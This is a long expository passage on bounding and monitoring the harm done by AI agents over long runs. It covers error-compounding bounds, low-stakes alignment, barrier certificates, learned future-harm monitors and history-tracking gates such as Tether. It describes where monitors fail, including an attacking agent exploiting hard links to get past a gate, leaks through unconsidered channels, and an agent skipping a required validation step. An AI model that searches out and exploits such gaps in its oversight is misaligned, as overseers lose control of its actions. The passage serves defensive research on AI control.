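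A wrong draft takes the bookkeeper a few minutes to delete and rewrite. After a wrong payment, the bookkeeper can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse. If the assistant deletes the invoice archive, the damage depends on whether there is a backup. If it sends a price list to a competitor, the bookkeeper can't undo the mistake, because the competitor can't be made to forget the prices. If it leaks a password, the bookkeeper can change it, but the damage depends on whether anyone has used it first.

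Suppose these mistakes have the following rates and costs in a job of 500 steps:

| Mistake | Rate per step, on the assistant's own runs | Average cost if the bookkeeper takes over at once | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft | 1 in 100 | €2 | €10 |
| Wrong payment | 1 in 5,000 | €1,000 | €100 |
| Deleted archive, with a backup | 1 in 50,000 | €500 | €5 |
| Leaked price list | 1 in 1,000,000 | €200,000 | €100 |

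The exact equation gives an average extra cost of €215 per run. Without a backup, a deleted archive might cost €20,000, which would raise the average to €410. But the bound uTε exceeds €1 million, because it multiplies the cost of a leak by a deviation rate that consists almost entirely of wrong drafts. Halving the number of wrong drafts would nearly halve ε but save only €5 per run. A company should therefore keep separate rates for cheap and expensive mistakes.

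The expensive mistakes are also the hardest to measure. To show with 95% confidence that leaks happen in fewer than one step in a million, the company would need about three million independent steps, or 6,000 runs, without a leak, so the €100 for leaks would in practice be a guess.

The harm from a wrong assumption is harder to estimate because it depends on what the expert notices. Suppose that in 1% of runs the assistant misreads the bookkeeper's message at step 9, and each of the remaining 491 steps then does 1 unit of harm. A bookkeeper who took over at step 10 and reread the message would avoid almost all of this harm. Measured against this bookkeeper, every later wrong step is a new deviation, so ε is about 1% and u is 1. A bookkeeper who trusted the assistant's note would keep making the same wrong payments. Only the misreading then counts as a deviation, so ε is 0.002% and u is 491.

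Both calculations give an average extra cost of about 4.9 per run, because the assistant does the same damage in both. But a tester who labels each step using the assistant's own notes is like the trusting bookkeeper, and will report a deviation rate nearly 500 times lower. A low ε is therefore reassuring only if the people who measured it would have noticed the wrong assumption.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning* (2022) studies tasks of this kind, in which the agent must work out a hidden fact from its history. It proves that if the history reveals the fact and early mistakes are recoverable, learners trained on their own runs can eventually match the expert's average performance. Learners trained only on the expert's runs struggle. The office assistant's history contains the bookkeeper's message, but by the time the assistant rereads it, the company may have paid suppliers who won't return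 the money.

### When recorded runs are enough

Recordings of an expert may never show the expert repairing a mistake, even one the expert could repair. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three regimes by what an agent could learn from unlimited recordings of expert runs.

In the Easy regime, the agent can copy the expert exactly. With enough recordings, training can reduce ε to zero. The agent then stays on the expert's path, so the harm a mistake would cause no longer matters.

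In the Hard regime, the agent cannot copy the expert exactly, so some errors remain however much data it receives. These errors lead to states that the expert never visits, and the recordings don't show how to act there. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the agent can also learn from the expert's answers in those states.

The Goldilocks regime lies between them. The agent makes some unavoidable errors, but the expert occasionally visits every state those errors lead to. Let C be the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the agent visits a state to how often the expert does. If ε is measured on the expert's runs, the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. For T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 5 and C = 4, the bound is 2, compared with 10 from the quadratic bound. Once C reaches 20, the new bound is no better than the quadratic one.

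Spencer and colleagues can remove C from the bound if the developer has a simulator. Their method, ALICE, runs the agent in the simulator to find which states it reaches, then gives more weight to the expert's recorded actions in those states. The extra cost is at most uT(ε + γ), where ε is now the error on the reweighted examples and γ allows for errors in the weights. The expert doesn't have to answer any new questions. However, ε may be larger than before, because the reweighting emphasises states where the agent had few examples.

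The same assistant can be in different regimes for different mistakes. The bookkeeper's records probably include badly addressed drafts and their corrections, so the assistant could learn to fix those from recordings, but the records contain no case in which the notes have March and April swapped. Taken literally, C is unusable for a language-model agent because the agent's states hardly ever repeat. A developer would have to group similar histories, and the result would depend on whether the same action is right for every history in a group.

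Good results on standard tests do not show that a task is in the Easy regime. Spencer and colleagues trained imitators on 25 expert runs for each of seven common control tasks. The imitator's average score was within 10% of the expert's on six tasks and about 20% lower on the seventh. They concluded that the tests were too easy to reveal the compounding errors that practitioners see in real systems. One example is a self-driving car that learns to predict braking from whether it was already braking. It predicts a human driver's actions well, but after braking once by mistake, it keeps braking.

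### What access to an expert adds

Letting the agent question an expert during training does not, in the worst case, make up for missing recordings. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that, with or without such questions, the agent can fall short of the expert by an amount of order |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of states and N is the number of training runs.

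The proof uses a task with one bad state that the learner can't leave. Any action other than the expert's leads there. If the learner tries a different action during training, it enters the bad state, and the expert can't teach it anything useful for the rest of that run. The best it can do is follow the expert at every step, which yields the same data as a recording of the expert. After training, it will sometimes meet a state it has never seen, guess wrongly and end up in the bad state.

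The 2020 result is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth because it applies to every possible learner. Their example shows only that a bad learner can exist, since a learner that had seen a single expert run would make no mistakes on it.

Asking the expert becomes valuable when mistakes are recoverable. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) adds one action that leads out of the bad state. The expert knows this action but never enters that state, so the action appears in no recording. If there are at least as many possible actions as steps, a learner that has only recordings is unlikely to find the right one in time. A learner that can ask the expert needs to enter the bad state only once during training to learn the action. Its extra loss is then of order u|S|T/N, compared with |S|T²/N for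 a learner that has only recordings.

With 100 states, runs of 100 steps and 100,000 training runs, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the results compare as follows:

| What the learner has | Limit on the extra cost per run |
|---|---|
| Recordings only, even if u is 5 | 10 |
| An expert to question, if mistakes are beyond repair | 10 |
| Recordings and an exact model of how the task responds to actions | 1 |
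| An expert to question, if u is 5 | 0.5 |

The third row comes from the 2020 paper and does not require mistakes to be recoverable. A learner with an exact model can work out where its actions lead, which helps it make better choices in states missing from the recordings. An office assistant would need an exact model of how suppliers will respond, and nobody has one.

These limits assume that each state and step may call for a different action, so the learner can't learn from similar cases. Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor of T in their guarantee by sharing parameters across steps, and Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) find the same improvement for experts who follow one linear rule at every step. The limits also concern what a learner can gain from an expert during training. During actual use, an expert who replaces wrong actions before they take effect can still prevent the fall.

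Questioning the expert can also help an agent that is too simple to copy it. Viano and colleagues proved that an agent that can question the expert about its own runs only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function (the equivalent of cost-to-go when counting rewards), not every choice the expert makes. They also proved that recordings alone are not enough for this without stronger assumptions. In simulated control tasks, their method did better than both behaviour cloning and an interactive method that copies actions, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. This matters for agents trained to imitate a larger model, although the experiments did not involve language models.

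### When every decision has low stakes

If no single mistake can do much harm, an AI system may only need to behave well on average. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) makes this argument precise. It treats the system's entire deployment as one long run, so T is the total number of decisions the system makes, and compares the system with an *aligned* model, one that acts as people would want it to. The argument has four premises.

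1. No decision matters much by itself. If the system behaves as the aligned model would from the next decision on, the choice it makes now changes the total value by at most ρ. This is the same idea as u, with the aligned model as the expert.
2. Developers can keep retraining the system on its recent decisions, with a delay of k decisions. The system must not be able to corrupt this process or seize resources before the retraining takes effect.
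3. The training objective correctly ranks good decisions above bad ones.
4. Training on past decisions works well enough that the system's average shortfall shrinks over time.

The total loss, compared with the aligned model, is therefore of order ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The system may behave badly for a while when its situation changes, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large, so developers don't need to foresee every unusual situation. The derivation adds up the loss from each decision, assuming that all later decisions are aligned, much as Ross and colleagues' proof does.

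Low stakes also make it possible to oversee a system by reviewing random decisions. At the rates assumed above, leaks cost the company an average of €0.20 per step and wrong drafts only €0.02. But a reviewer who checks 1,000 random steps will find about ten wrong drafts and has only a 0.1% chance of seeing a leak. If no mistake can cost more than a few euros, significant losses must come from frequent mistakes, and a random sample will include those.

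The fourth premise has been proved only for simple learning problems with convex losses, which do not include neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks and says he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise. The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. Suppose ρ is €50 and the company retrains its assistant after every 500-step job. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on the average loss is €25 per decision after a million decisions, or 2,000 jobs, and €2.50 after 100 million. If many copies of the assistant work at once, k has to include all their decisions, since they can all make the same mistake before the company retrains them.

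In practice, people often can't tell in advance which decisions have low stakes. Opening the bookkeeper's message looked harmless. Waghmare and Sufi tried to classify 536 agent tools by how far their effects can be undone. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, their draft label differed from the one implied by the tool's own description. An AI-assisted reviewer's ratings matched their labels in only 75 of 148 cases. Rough labels can still help, since a guard based on their classes did well in recorded runs. In the 29 attacks that could be traced to an action, the guard stopped that action every time, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing stopped it in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. But a guarantee based on ρ needs a true upper limit, so one misjudged tool is enough to invalidate it.

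Christiano separates the low-stakes case from the problem of preventing catastrophes so that researchers can work on it by itself. He does not assume that the real world has low stakes. He also warns that a system can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes, because a situation could deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces" that humans cannot understand.

Small irreversible losses can add up in the same way in an office. If the assistant overpays by €2 at every tenth step, it loses €100 per job and €200,000 over 2,000 jobs, as much as one leaked price list costs. No single overpayment is worth the time it would take to recover. If reviewers recognise the overpayments as mistakes, retraining can stop them early, although it won't bring back the money already lost. If they don't, the third premise fails and the losses keep growing in proportion to the number of decisions.

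## Checks that score future harm

A run can fail through a series of actions that each pass a *present-harm check*, which tests whether an action does damage now. Some step checks are therefore *future-harm checks*, which estimate how much an action raises the chance that the run ends badly.

*DreamGuard* gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Suppose the office assistant similarly opens the company's confidential price list to check an invoice, saves a copy in the invoice folder and later sends a supplier a link to that folder. It shares the folder in about one job in five.

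| Action | Damage visible in the action itself | Chance of a leak before the job ends |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | none | 0.1% |
| Opens the price list | none | 0.3% |
| Saves a copy in the invoice folder | none | 20% |
| Sends a supplier the link | none | 100% |

A present-harm check that receives only the proposed action passes all three actions, and the list leaks. A future-harm check can stop the copying because copying raises the chance of a leak by 19.7 percentage points, even though nobody outside the company has seen the list yet.

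### From a limit per step to a limit for the run

Let h be a score that gives every state a number of at least 0. Suppose that h is at least 1 in every failed state and that, from any other state, the next step raises h by at most c on average. Then

P(run fails within T steps) ≤ h(start) + cT.

The proof is short.

1. Freeze the score when the run first fails, so that nothing that happens afterwards can lower it.
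2. The frozen score rises by at most c per step on average. Before a failure this is the assumption, and after a failure the score stays the same.
3. After T steps, its average over all possible runs is therefore at most h(start) + cT.
4. The frozen score is at least 1 in every run that has failed and at least 0 in every other run. Its average is therefore at least the probability of failure.

If the office assistant starts with a score of 0.1% and c is 0.001 percentage points, the risk over 500 steps is at most 0.1% + 0.5%, or 0.6%.

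A gate can enforce the limit by calculating the average score after each proposed action and blocking the action if the rise exceeds c. With c this small, it would block even opening the price list, which raises the score by 0.2 points. But the proof requires only a limit on the sum of the rises, so the gate can give the whole run an allowance of 0.5 points and deduct each expected rise from it. Opening the list then uses 0.2 points, and copying it would exceed the remaining 0.3. The gate also needs a fallback that never raises the score, such as stopping and calling the bookkeeper.

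This bound limits every action that the gate lets through, whichever agent proposes it, so unlike the conformal guarantees, it doesn't require future violations to resemble the labelled ones. A company could replace the assistant's model and keep the bound, provided that the score is still correct.

The union bound is the special case where h is 0 until the run fails and 1 afterwards. The average rise in h is then the chance of failing at the next step, and the bound becomes Tr. A more informative score can give a tighter bound because it can also fall. If c is 0, so the score never rises on average, the risk is at most h(start), however long the run is. If h is the chance of failure when the expert takes over, its rises are the increases in the expert's cost-to-go that the proof of the uTε bound adds up.

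### Barrier certificates

The result comes from stochastic stability theory, the study of whether systems with random disturbances stay under control. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) traces it to Harold Kushner, who developed it in the 1960s. Control engineers call h a *stochastic barrier function* or *barrier certificate* and use it to prove that a machine will probably stay within a safe region. As *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) points out, the conditions concern single states and steps, but engineers can use them to draw a conclusion about the whole run without simulating it.

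Santoyo and colleagues also give a tighter bound for scores that tend to shrink. If the score shrinks by a fixed share at each step before at most c is added, and c is no larger than that share, the risk is at most 1 − (1 − h(start))(1 − c)^T. With a starting score of 0 and a c of 0.002, this bound is 63% over 500 steps, while h(start) + cT reaches 1. The tighter bound has the same form as the earlier product formula but doesn't require the steps to be independent.

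Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, address the problem that a controller can keep the risk small at every instant and still let it build up over time. Planning far ahead at every instant would avoid this, but it can be too slow for a car or a robot. Their controller looks only an instant ahead, but it checks the probability of staying safe over the whole period and never lets it fall on average. They regard bounds of Kushner's type as conservative, since these can be well above the true risk and make a controller more cautious than necessary. Their method avoids this by calculating the probability itself, but that requires the system's equations of motion and an accurate view of its state, and an office assistant has neither.

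### When the score is wrong

The guarantee holds only if both conditions are true in every state that the agent reaches. A leak through a channel that nobody considered would be a failed state with a score near 0. The score may also rise by up to c + d in some states, which increases the bound by d times the average number of visits to those states. If d is one percentage point and the office assistant averages five such visits per run, its bound rises from 0.6% to 5.6%. A test on ordinary runs may never show this increase, because the agent's own mistakes can determine how often it visits those states.

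A learned score is especially likely to have such gaps. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) represents h as a neural network and verifies mathematically that the network meets the conditions. That verification relies on a model that may differ from the real system.

In October 2026, two groups published ways to test a certificate while the system is in use. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a robot that moves towards a target in tiny steps and slips backwards a quarter of the time. The score is its distance from the target, which falls on average, and this proves that the robot will arrive. If a slope on part of the real route makes slips more likely, the distance no longer falls fast enough there, and the proof fails even though the certificate is right everywhere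 else. Their monitor checks a single run and raises an alarm when the score changes in ways that would be very unlikely if the certificate were right.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar monitor for certificates whose score should never rise on average. One rise can happen by chance, but repeated rises are evidence against the certificate. If the certificate is correct, the chance of any false alarm during the run stays below a level the user sets in advance.

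The experimenters tested the monitor on a robot arm with a learned policy that turns images and instructions into movements. The arm attempted three household tasks while they introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. Without the monitor, the arm left its safe area in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When the monitor's alarm was used to stop the arm, this fell to 19. The tasks rarely succeeded either way (6.7% without the stop and 5.6% with it). In some of the missed cases, the arm left the area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

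These figures come from a setting that favours early alarms. The nominal false-alarm level was 10%, but Cao and colleagues' formula allows up to about 27% at this setting. With a true 10% limit, the arm left its safe area in 40 runs.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, but it does not predict a failure. In one simulated system with an added disturbance, 47% of a million runs raised an alarm and none became unsafe. A run can also move towards danger without raising an alarm if its score changes in ways the certificate allows.

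For the office assistant, such a test would often come too late. The robot's score changes a little at every step, so the monitor has changes to measure. If the assistant's score misses a danger, it may stay near 0 until the price list leaks and then jump to 1, so the leak would be the first evidence that the score was wrong.

### A Markov chain learned from past runs

Researchers have built several future-harm checks for language-model agents, but most estimate the risk without proving that the estimate meets the two conditions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reduces each state to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it counts how often each combination of facts follows another. It uses these counts to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chances of the next state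 depend only on the present one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on a household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, using tasks from the benchmark SafeAgentBench.

| Response when predicted safety falls below the threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
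|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, threshold 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, threshold 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, threshold 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, threshold 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it continue, threshold 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

If the predictions were exact and stopping were always safe, a 90% threshold would guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%. The starting state must also pass the test, so any run that begins has at most a 10% chance of failing, and stopping can only lower that chance. The observed failure rate of 2.6% is consistent with this bound, but a monitor that stops nearly every run could also produce a rate that low, and only a tenth of the tasks were completed.

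The monitor also gave warnings before the violation in all seven driving scenarios tested. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a threshold of 70%, which also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before the violation.

These results don't guarantee that the predictions are accurate. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. By their analysis, estimating the probability of safety to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at least 185 runs for driving and at least 530 for the household tasks, some of which need up to 100,000. Even that many runs would not help if the chosen facts left out something important. A warning also changes what the agent does next, but the chain was learned from runs recorded before deployment.

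### Risk levels that never fall

The monitor in *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) records more specific facts: the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The chain is *absorbing*, so a run that reaches "violated" never leaves it. Repeatedly multiplying the table of one-step probabilities by itself gives the chance of a violation within any given number of steps.

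The chains were fitted to 285 runs of Claude Sonnet, and the monitor was tested on another 72 from the same 40 tasks. It caught 94.7% of the violating runs, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violating runs and flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

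Future-harm scores do better in the comparison, but the type of task may explain most of their advantage. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 runs in system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start would catch 97% of the violating runs and flag 12% of the safe ones. The monitor's figures are almost the same, so the test doesn't show how much following each run step by step adds.

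Combining the task types in one chain also distorts its estimates, much as mixing easy and hard tasks distorts METR's curves. The chance of a violation within five steps is 46.3% from the "mild" level but only 29.5% from the more serious "critical" level. "Mild" states occur disproportionately in communication tasks, where violations are most common. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore use a separate chain for each type of task.

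The labels may also make the violation rates too high. The monitor records that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but doesn't check the email's contents, so an agent that removed all the sensitive details would still count as having violated the rules. Statistical tests also rejected the assumption that the next risk level depends only on the present one, although a model with a longer memory detected no more violations. The calculated probabilities are therefore estimates for these tasks and labels, and nobody has shown that they are upper limits.

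### Predicting the state after an action

*DreamGuard* replaces the hand-picked facts with a learned summary. A small neural network compresses the run so far into a fixed-length list of numbers and predicts how they would change if the agent took the proposed action. From the predicted state, it calculates one score for immediate harm and another for harm that is building up. In training, the target for the second score is 1 at a harmful step and at the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. The second score therefore measures closeness to a labelled harm, not the probability of failure, so it can't directly replace h.

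The network was trained on the SafetyDrift runs. It was very accurate on held-out runs from that set, but less accurate on three other benchmarks with the same thresholds.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Unsafe runs flagged before the first harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | not compared here |
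| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | not compared here |

In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, the check raised the share of 48 unsafe cases that the agent handled safely from 19% to 73%, while useful work on 52 harmless cases fell only from 94% to 90%. The check took about 25 milliseconds per action, which is fast enough to use at every step.

Calibrating on safe runs does not limit missed violations, and the AgentDojo results show how much the false-alarm rate can rise on unfamiliar runs. In the live test, the target allowed false alarms in 60% of safe runs.

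### A certified score from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes closest to a proved bound for language-model agents. Like the monitor with the kitchen stove, its monitor describes each state by a few facts and learns from logs what each action leads to. But it also works out how wrong the learned probabilities could be, then calculates the highest chance of harm consistent with the logs, assuming the agent always picks the most dangerous action the gate permits. Where the logs contain too few examples of an action, it assumes the worst of the outcomes engineers have listed as possible.

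The resulting limit holds, at a chosen confidence level, for every agent behind the gate. Seven agents, six of them built on open-weight models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs in a file-system sandbox. When the experimenters included a danger that was missing from the logs, the gate remained reliable, but a simpler method that relied on the learned probabilities certified the system as safe and then failed.

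The proof still assumes that the engineers list every possible outcome of each action, that stopping is always safe, and that the environment responds in the same way whichever agent acts. It also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the history that affects the next state. If they leave something out, the limit grows by Tη/2, where η is the largest total change that the rest of the history can make to the next state's probabilities. Over 500 steps, η must be at most 0.00004 to keep this increase within one percentage point.

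The data requirement is also severe if an action that could directly cause harm must remain available throughout a long run. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, and the company wants 95% confidence. By Baheri and Wei's formula, limiting the added uncertainty to one in 50,000 per step takes about ten billion logged uses of such an action, even if none of them caused harm. An action with only one possible outcome needs no such data. The method is therefore most practical when the gate can forbid the dangerous actions and software rules fix the outcomes of most others, as they do in a file system but not when the agent emails a supplier.

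## Failures that no single step shows

Imagine that the office assistant's gate never errs. It judges correctly everything that the run so far reveals about the next action, so fallible judges and calibration are no longer a problem. Runs could still fail, because some rules concern more than one action. The company might want these four:

| Rule | What a violation consists of |
|---|---|
| Pay only suppliers on the approved list | One payment |
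| Pay no supplier more than €10,000 in a day | Several payments that are acceptable one by one |
| Send the supplier a notice after every payment | A payment that no notice ever follows |
| Keep confidential information from influencing messages to suppliers | A difference between two runs |

A gate with a record of past payments can enforce the approved list and the daily limit. Even a perfect gate cannot enforce the rules on notices and confidential information unless the company changes the rules, the tools or what the assistant can read.

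### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before it takes a forbidden one, as firewalls and operating systems do. It shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions.

1. The monitor watches one run, so each run must keep or break the rule by itself.
2. The monitor can't see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. It therefore can't let a run break the rule in the hope that a later step will put things right. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that follows may repair it.
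3. The monitor has to halt the program at some definite step, so every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets these conditions is called a *safety property*, a technical term that has little to do with harm. "Send no email on Sundays" is a safety property, although breaking it may hurt nobody. Customers may lose money if a company breaks the rule "Refund every overcharge eventually", but that rule isn't a safety property.

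A monitor can't enforce even some safety properties, because it doesn't control everything the rule mentions. If a rule says that no supplier may wait more than 30 days for its money, it is clear when the rule has been broken, but a monitor can't stop the days from passing. Schneider points out that if the limit is counted in the program's own steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit. Halting technically satisfies the rule, but it leaves the supplier unpaid.

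Ray proves a matching result for agent gates, which don't have to end the run. The gate must be *sound*, meaning that no run breaks the rule whatever the agent proposes, and *transparent*, meaning that it changes nothing when the agent's own proposals keep the rule. If the judgments it relies on are always right, a gate can meet both requirements for exactly the safety properties its memory can track, excluding rules that forbid every run.

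One half of the proof describes the gate, which tracks the state of the run and blocks only actions that would break the rule. The other half shows that a transparent gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule isn't a safety property, there is a forbidden run that could, at every step, still continue in a way the rule allows. The gate must let each next action through because the agent may be about to continue in that allowed way. It therefore allows the whole forbidden run, even though each decision was justified. Ray shows that gates that decide partly at random, or that substitute other actions, face the same limit.

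A company can give up transparency, the requirement that a gate leave acceptable runs unchanged, and enforce a stricter rule than the one it wants. Schneider notes that ruling out additional runs never violates a safety property. This holds even in the extreme case of a gate that blocks everything.

### Rules about the history

The daily limit is a safety property because the payment that takes the total past €10,000 completes the violation. Ray's gate keeps a counter for each supplier and day, and blocks any payment that would push the counter past the limit. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an assistant that could put tomorrow's date on a payment would get a fresh allowance. Other history rules need less memory, such as a single yes-or-no flag to stop all messages after the user withdraws permission.

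Such rules could also have prevented some of the damage from the assistant's misreading of the bookkeeper's message, which led it to pay the March suppliers twice. "Pay no invoice twice" is a safety property, and a gate could enforce it with a list of paid invoices, as long as it includes payments from before the run began. Another gate could block any message about a payment missing from the bank's records, which would have stopped the false assurances to the April suppliers. Neither gate would have to detect the misreading, but somebody has to think of each rule beforehand, and neither rule would make the assistant pay the April invoices.

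*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how an agent behaves when each action is permitted on its own but the actions together are not. The agent, the open model Qwen3-30B, was given a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. It did the task 60 times under each of three conditions.

| Check on the agent's actions | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
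|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total of what the agent has disclosed | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. Checking each action against the purpose could hardly have helped, because every disclosure served the purpose. The running total blocked nothing in two further sets of 60 runs in which the agent had no reason to exceed the limit.

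The zero is expected, because a check that refuses any disclosure beyond the limit will produce it whenever the software works. Pandey and colleagues interpret it this way too. They also found that another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a check. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can fail in this way often on one artificial task, but not how often agents in general do so.

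History rules can also govern the order of steps. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in which an agent processed video from a car's camera. The agent estimated the car's own motion, then used the estimate to pick out moving objects. Its instructions required it to validate the estimate before any later step used it, but the agent skipped this. The final output still passed its format check. A bad estimate could have led the car's planning software to treat a pedestrian as part of the background.

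One monitor turns the tool calls so far into a list of events and blocks a call if a required earlier event is missing. On 152 labelled runs, it detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Since the final check is exact logic, the errors probably arise earlier, when the system translates written instructions into rules and raw logs into events. The monitor also depends on a complete record of tool calls, so it can't catch violations inside a script whose actions aren't recorded.

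The rules themselves may contain mistakes, such as a limit that can never take effect. Ray shows that a program can always determine whether a rule can ever be broken if the rule's counters only go up and the rule compares them only with fixed limits. No program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that also go down and may test whether these are zero. Ray's positive result would not cover a company that wanted refunds to free up room under its payment caps. A gate could still enforce the company's rules, but the company would have no general method for finding this kind of mistake in them.

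### A history rule with a machine-checked proof

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, built a gate for coding agents that keeps a history of earlier actions. They illustrate it with three commands. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, overwrites the report with a confidential list of servers, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a check that receives only the command must treat them alike. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second because its history includes the overwrite.

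Tether attaches a label, such as "public" or "secret", to every file. When the agent copies a file, the label stays with the contents through any number of copies. The agent has a label too, so once it reads a secret file, Tether treats everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly secret.

A command's text doesn't always show which files it will open or where it will send data. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. From this record, Tether infers a series of simple actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all of them, Tether applies the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

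Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved seven properties of it. One is that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. Another is that the agent can't gain higher privileges after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs use induction to show that if a property holds after some number of steps, no action the policy permits can make it false at the next step. The properties therefore hold for runs of any length. In the union bound Tr, the risk per step r is exactly zero, so the bound is zero for any T.

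That zero applies to a model of the computer, and it holds for the real computer only if the two match. The operating system, the recording software, the network filter and Lean must all work correctly, and the agent must be unable to tamper with them. The labels must be right, because a secret file labelled public gets no protection. Most importantly, the inferred actions must include everything that a command does. Sistla and colleagues tested this inference with randomly generated workflows but did not prove it correct.

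Sistla and colleagues set an agent to attack the system on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% against an early version to 0% two versions later, after they had fixed gaps such as a failure to follow hard links, which give one file several names. Schneider described the same difficulty in 2000, noting that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including ways deep in the system. An agent that finds such a gap can use it at every step and in every run, whereas a language-model judge's misses are random. A failure rate from runs in which no agent looked for gaps is therefore weak evidence about runs in which one does.

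On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether stopped more attacks than two versions of Claude Code's auto mode that used Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier. However, the version that also received Tether's policy stopped fewer harmless runs than Tether did.

| Gate | Attacks stopped, of 344 | Harmless runs stopped, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 |
| Auto mode with its default rules | 315 | 155 |
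| Auto mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 | 55 |

The comparison favours Tether, because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model. Of the other runs that Sistla and colleagues could replay, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgment about content. For example, no rule about where data may flow would catch an agent putting harmful code into a file it has permission to edit.

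Tether's stricter rule stopped 74 harmless runs. In 17 of them, the agent had used commands, such as a search of the whole disk, that open confidential files along the way. Tether can't detect whether the agent used the contents of those files, so it treats them as used. In 50 of the others, the agent edited protected files when the task had not asked it to, and a company might well want to stop such edits.

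### Rules that something must happen

The rule that a notice must follow every payment isn't a safety property, because a gate can't detect a violation at any step. However long ago the payment was made, the notice may still come. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply failed in the same way.

Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the seller has provided the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller may stop acting.

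*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, which can hold an action back while the program carries on as if the action had succeeded, and can insert actions of its own. To enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, this monitor holds each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases both. If no confirmation comes, the payment never goes out. Databases handle transactions similarly, applying a group of changes together or not at all.

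The method works when a run that keeps the rule repeatedly reaches a point where nothing is outstanding, because the monitor can then release what it is holding. Ligatti and colleagues call such rules *renewal properties*. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run keeps it exactly when infinitely many of the run's beginnings do. All safety properties qualify, and so do many rules that require something to happen.

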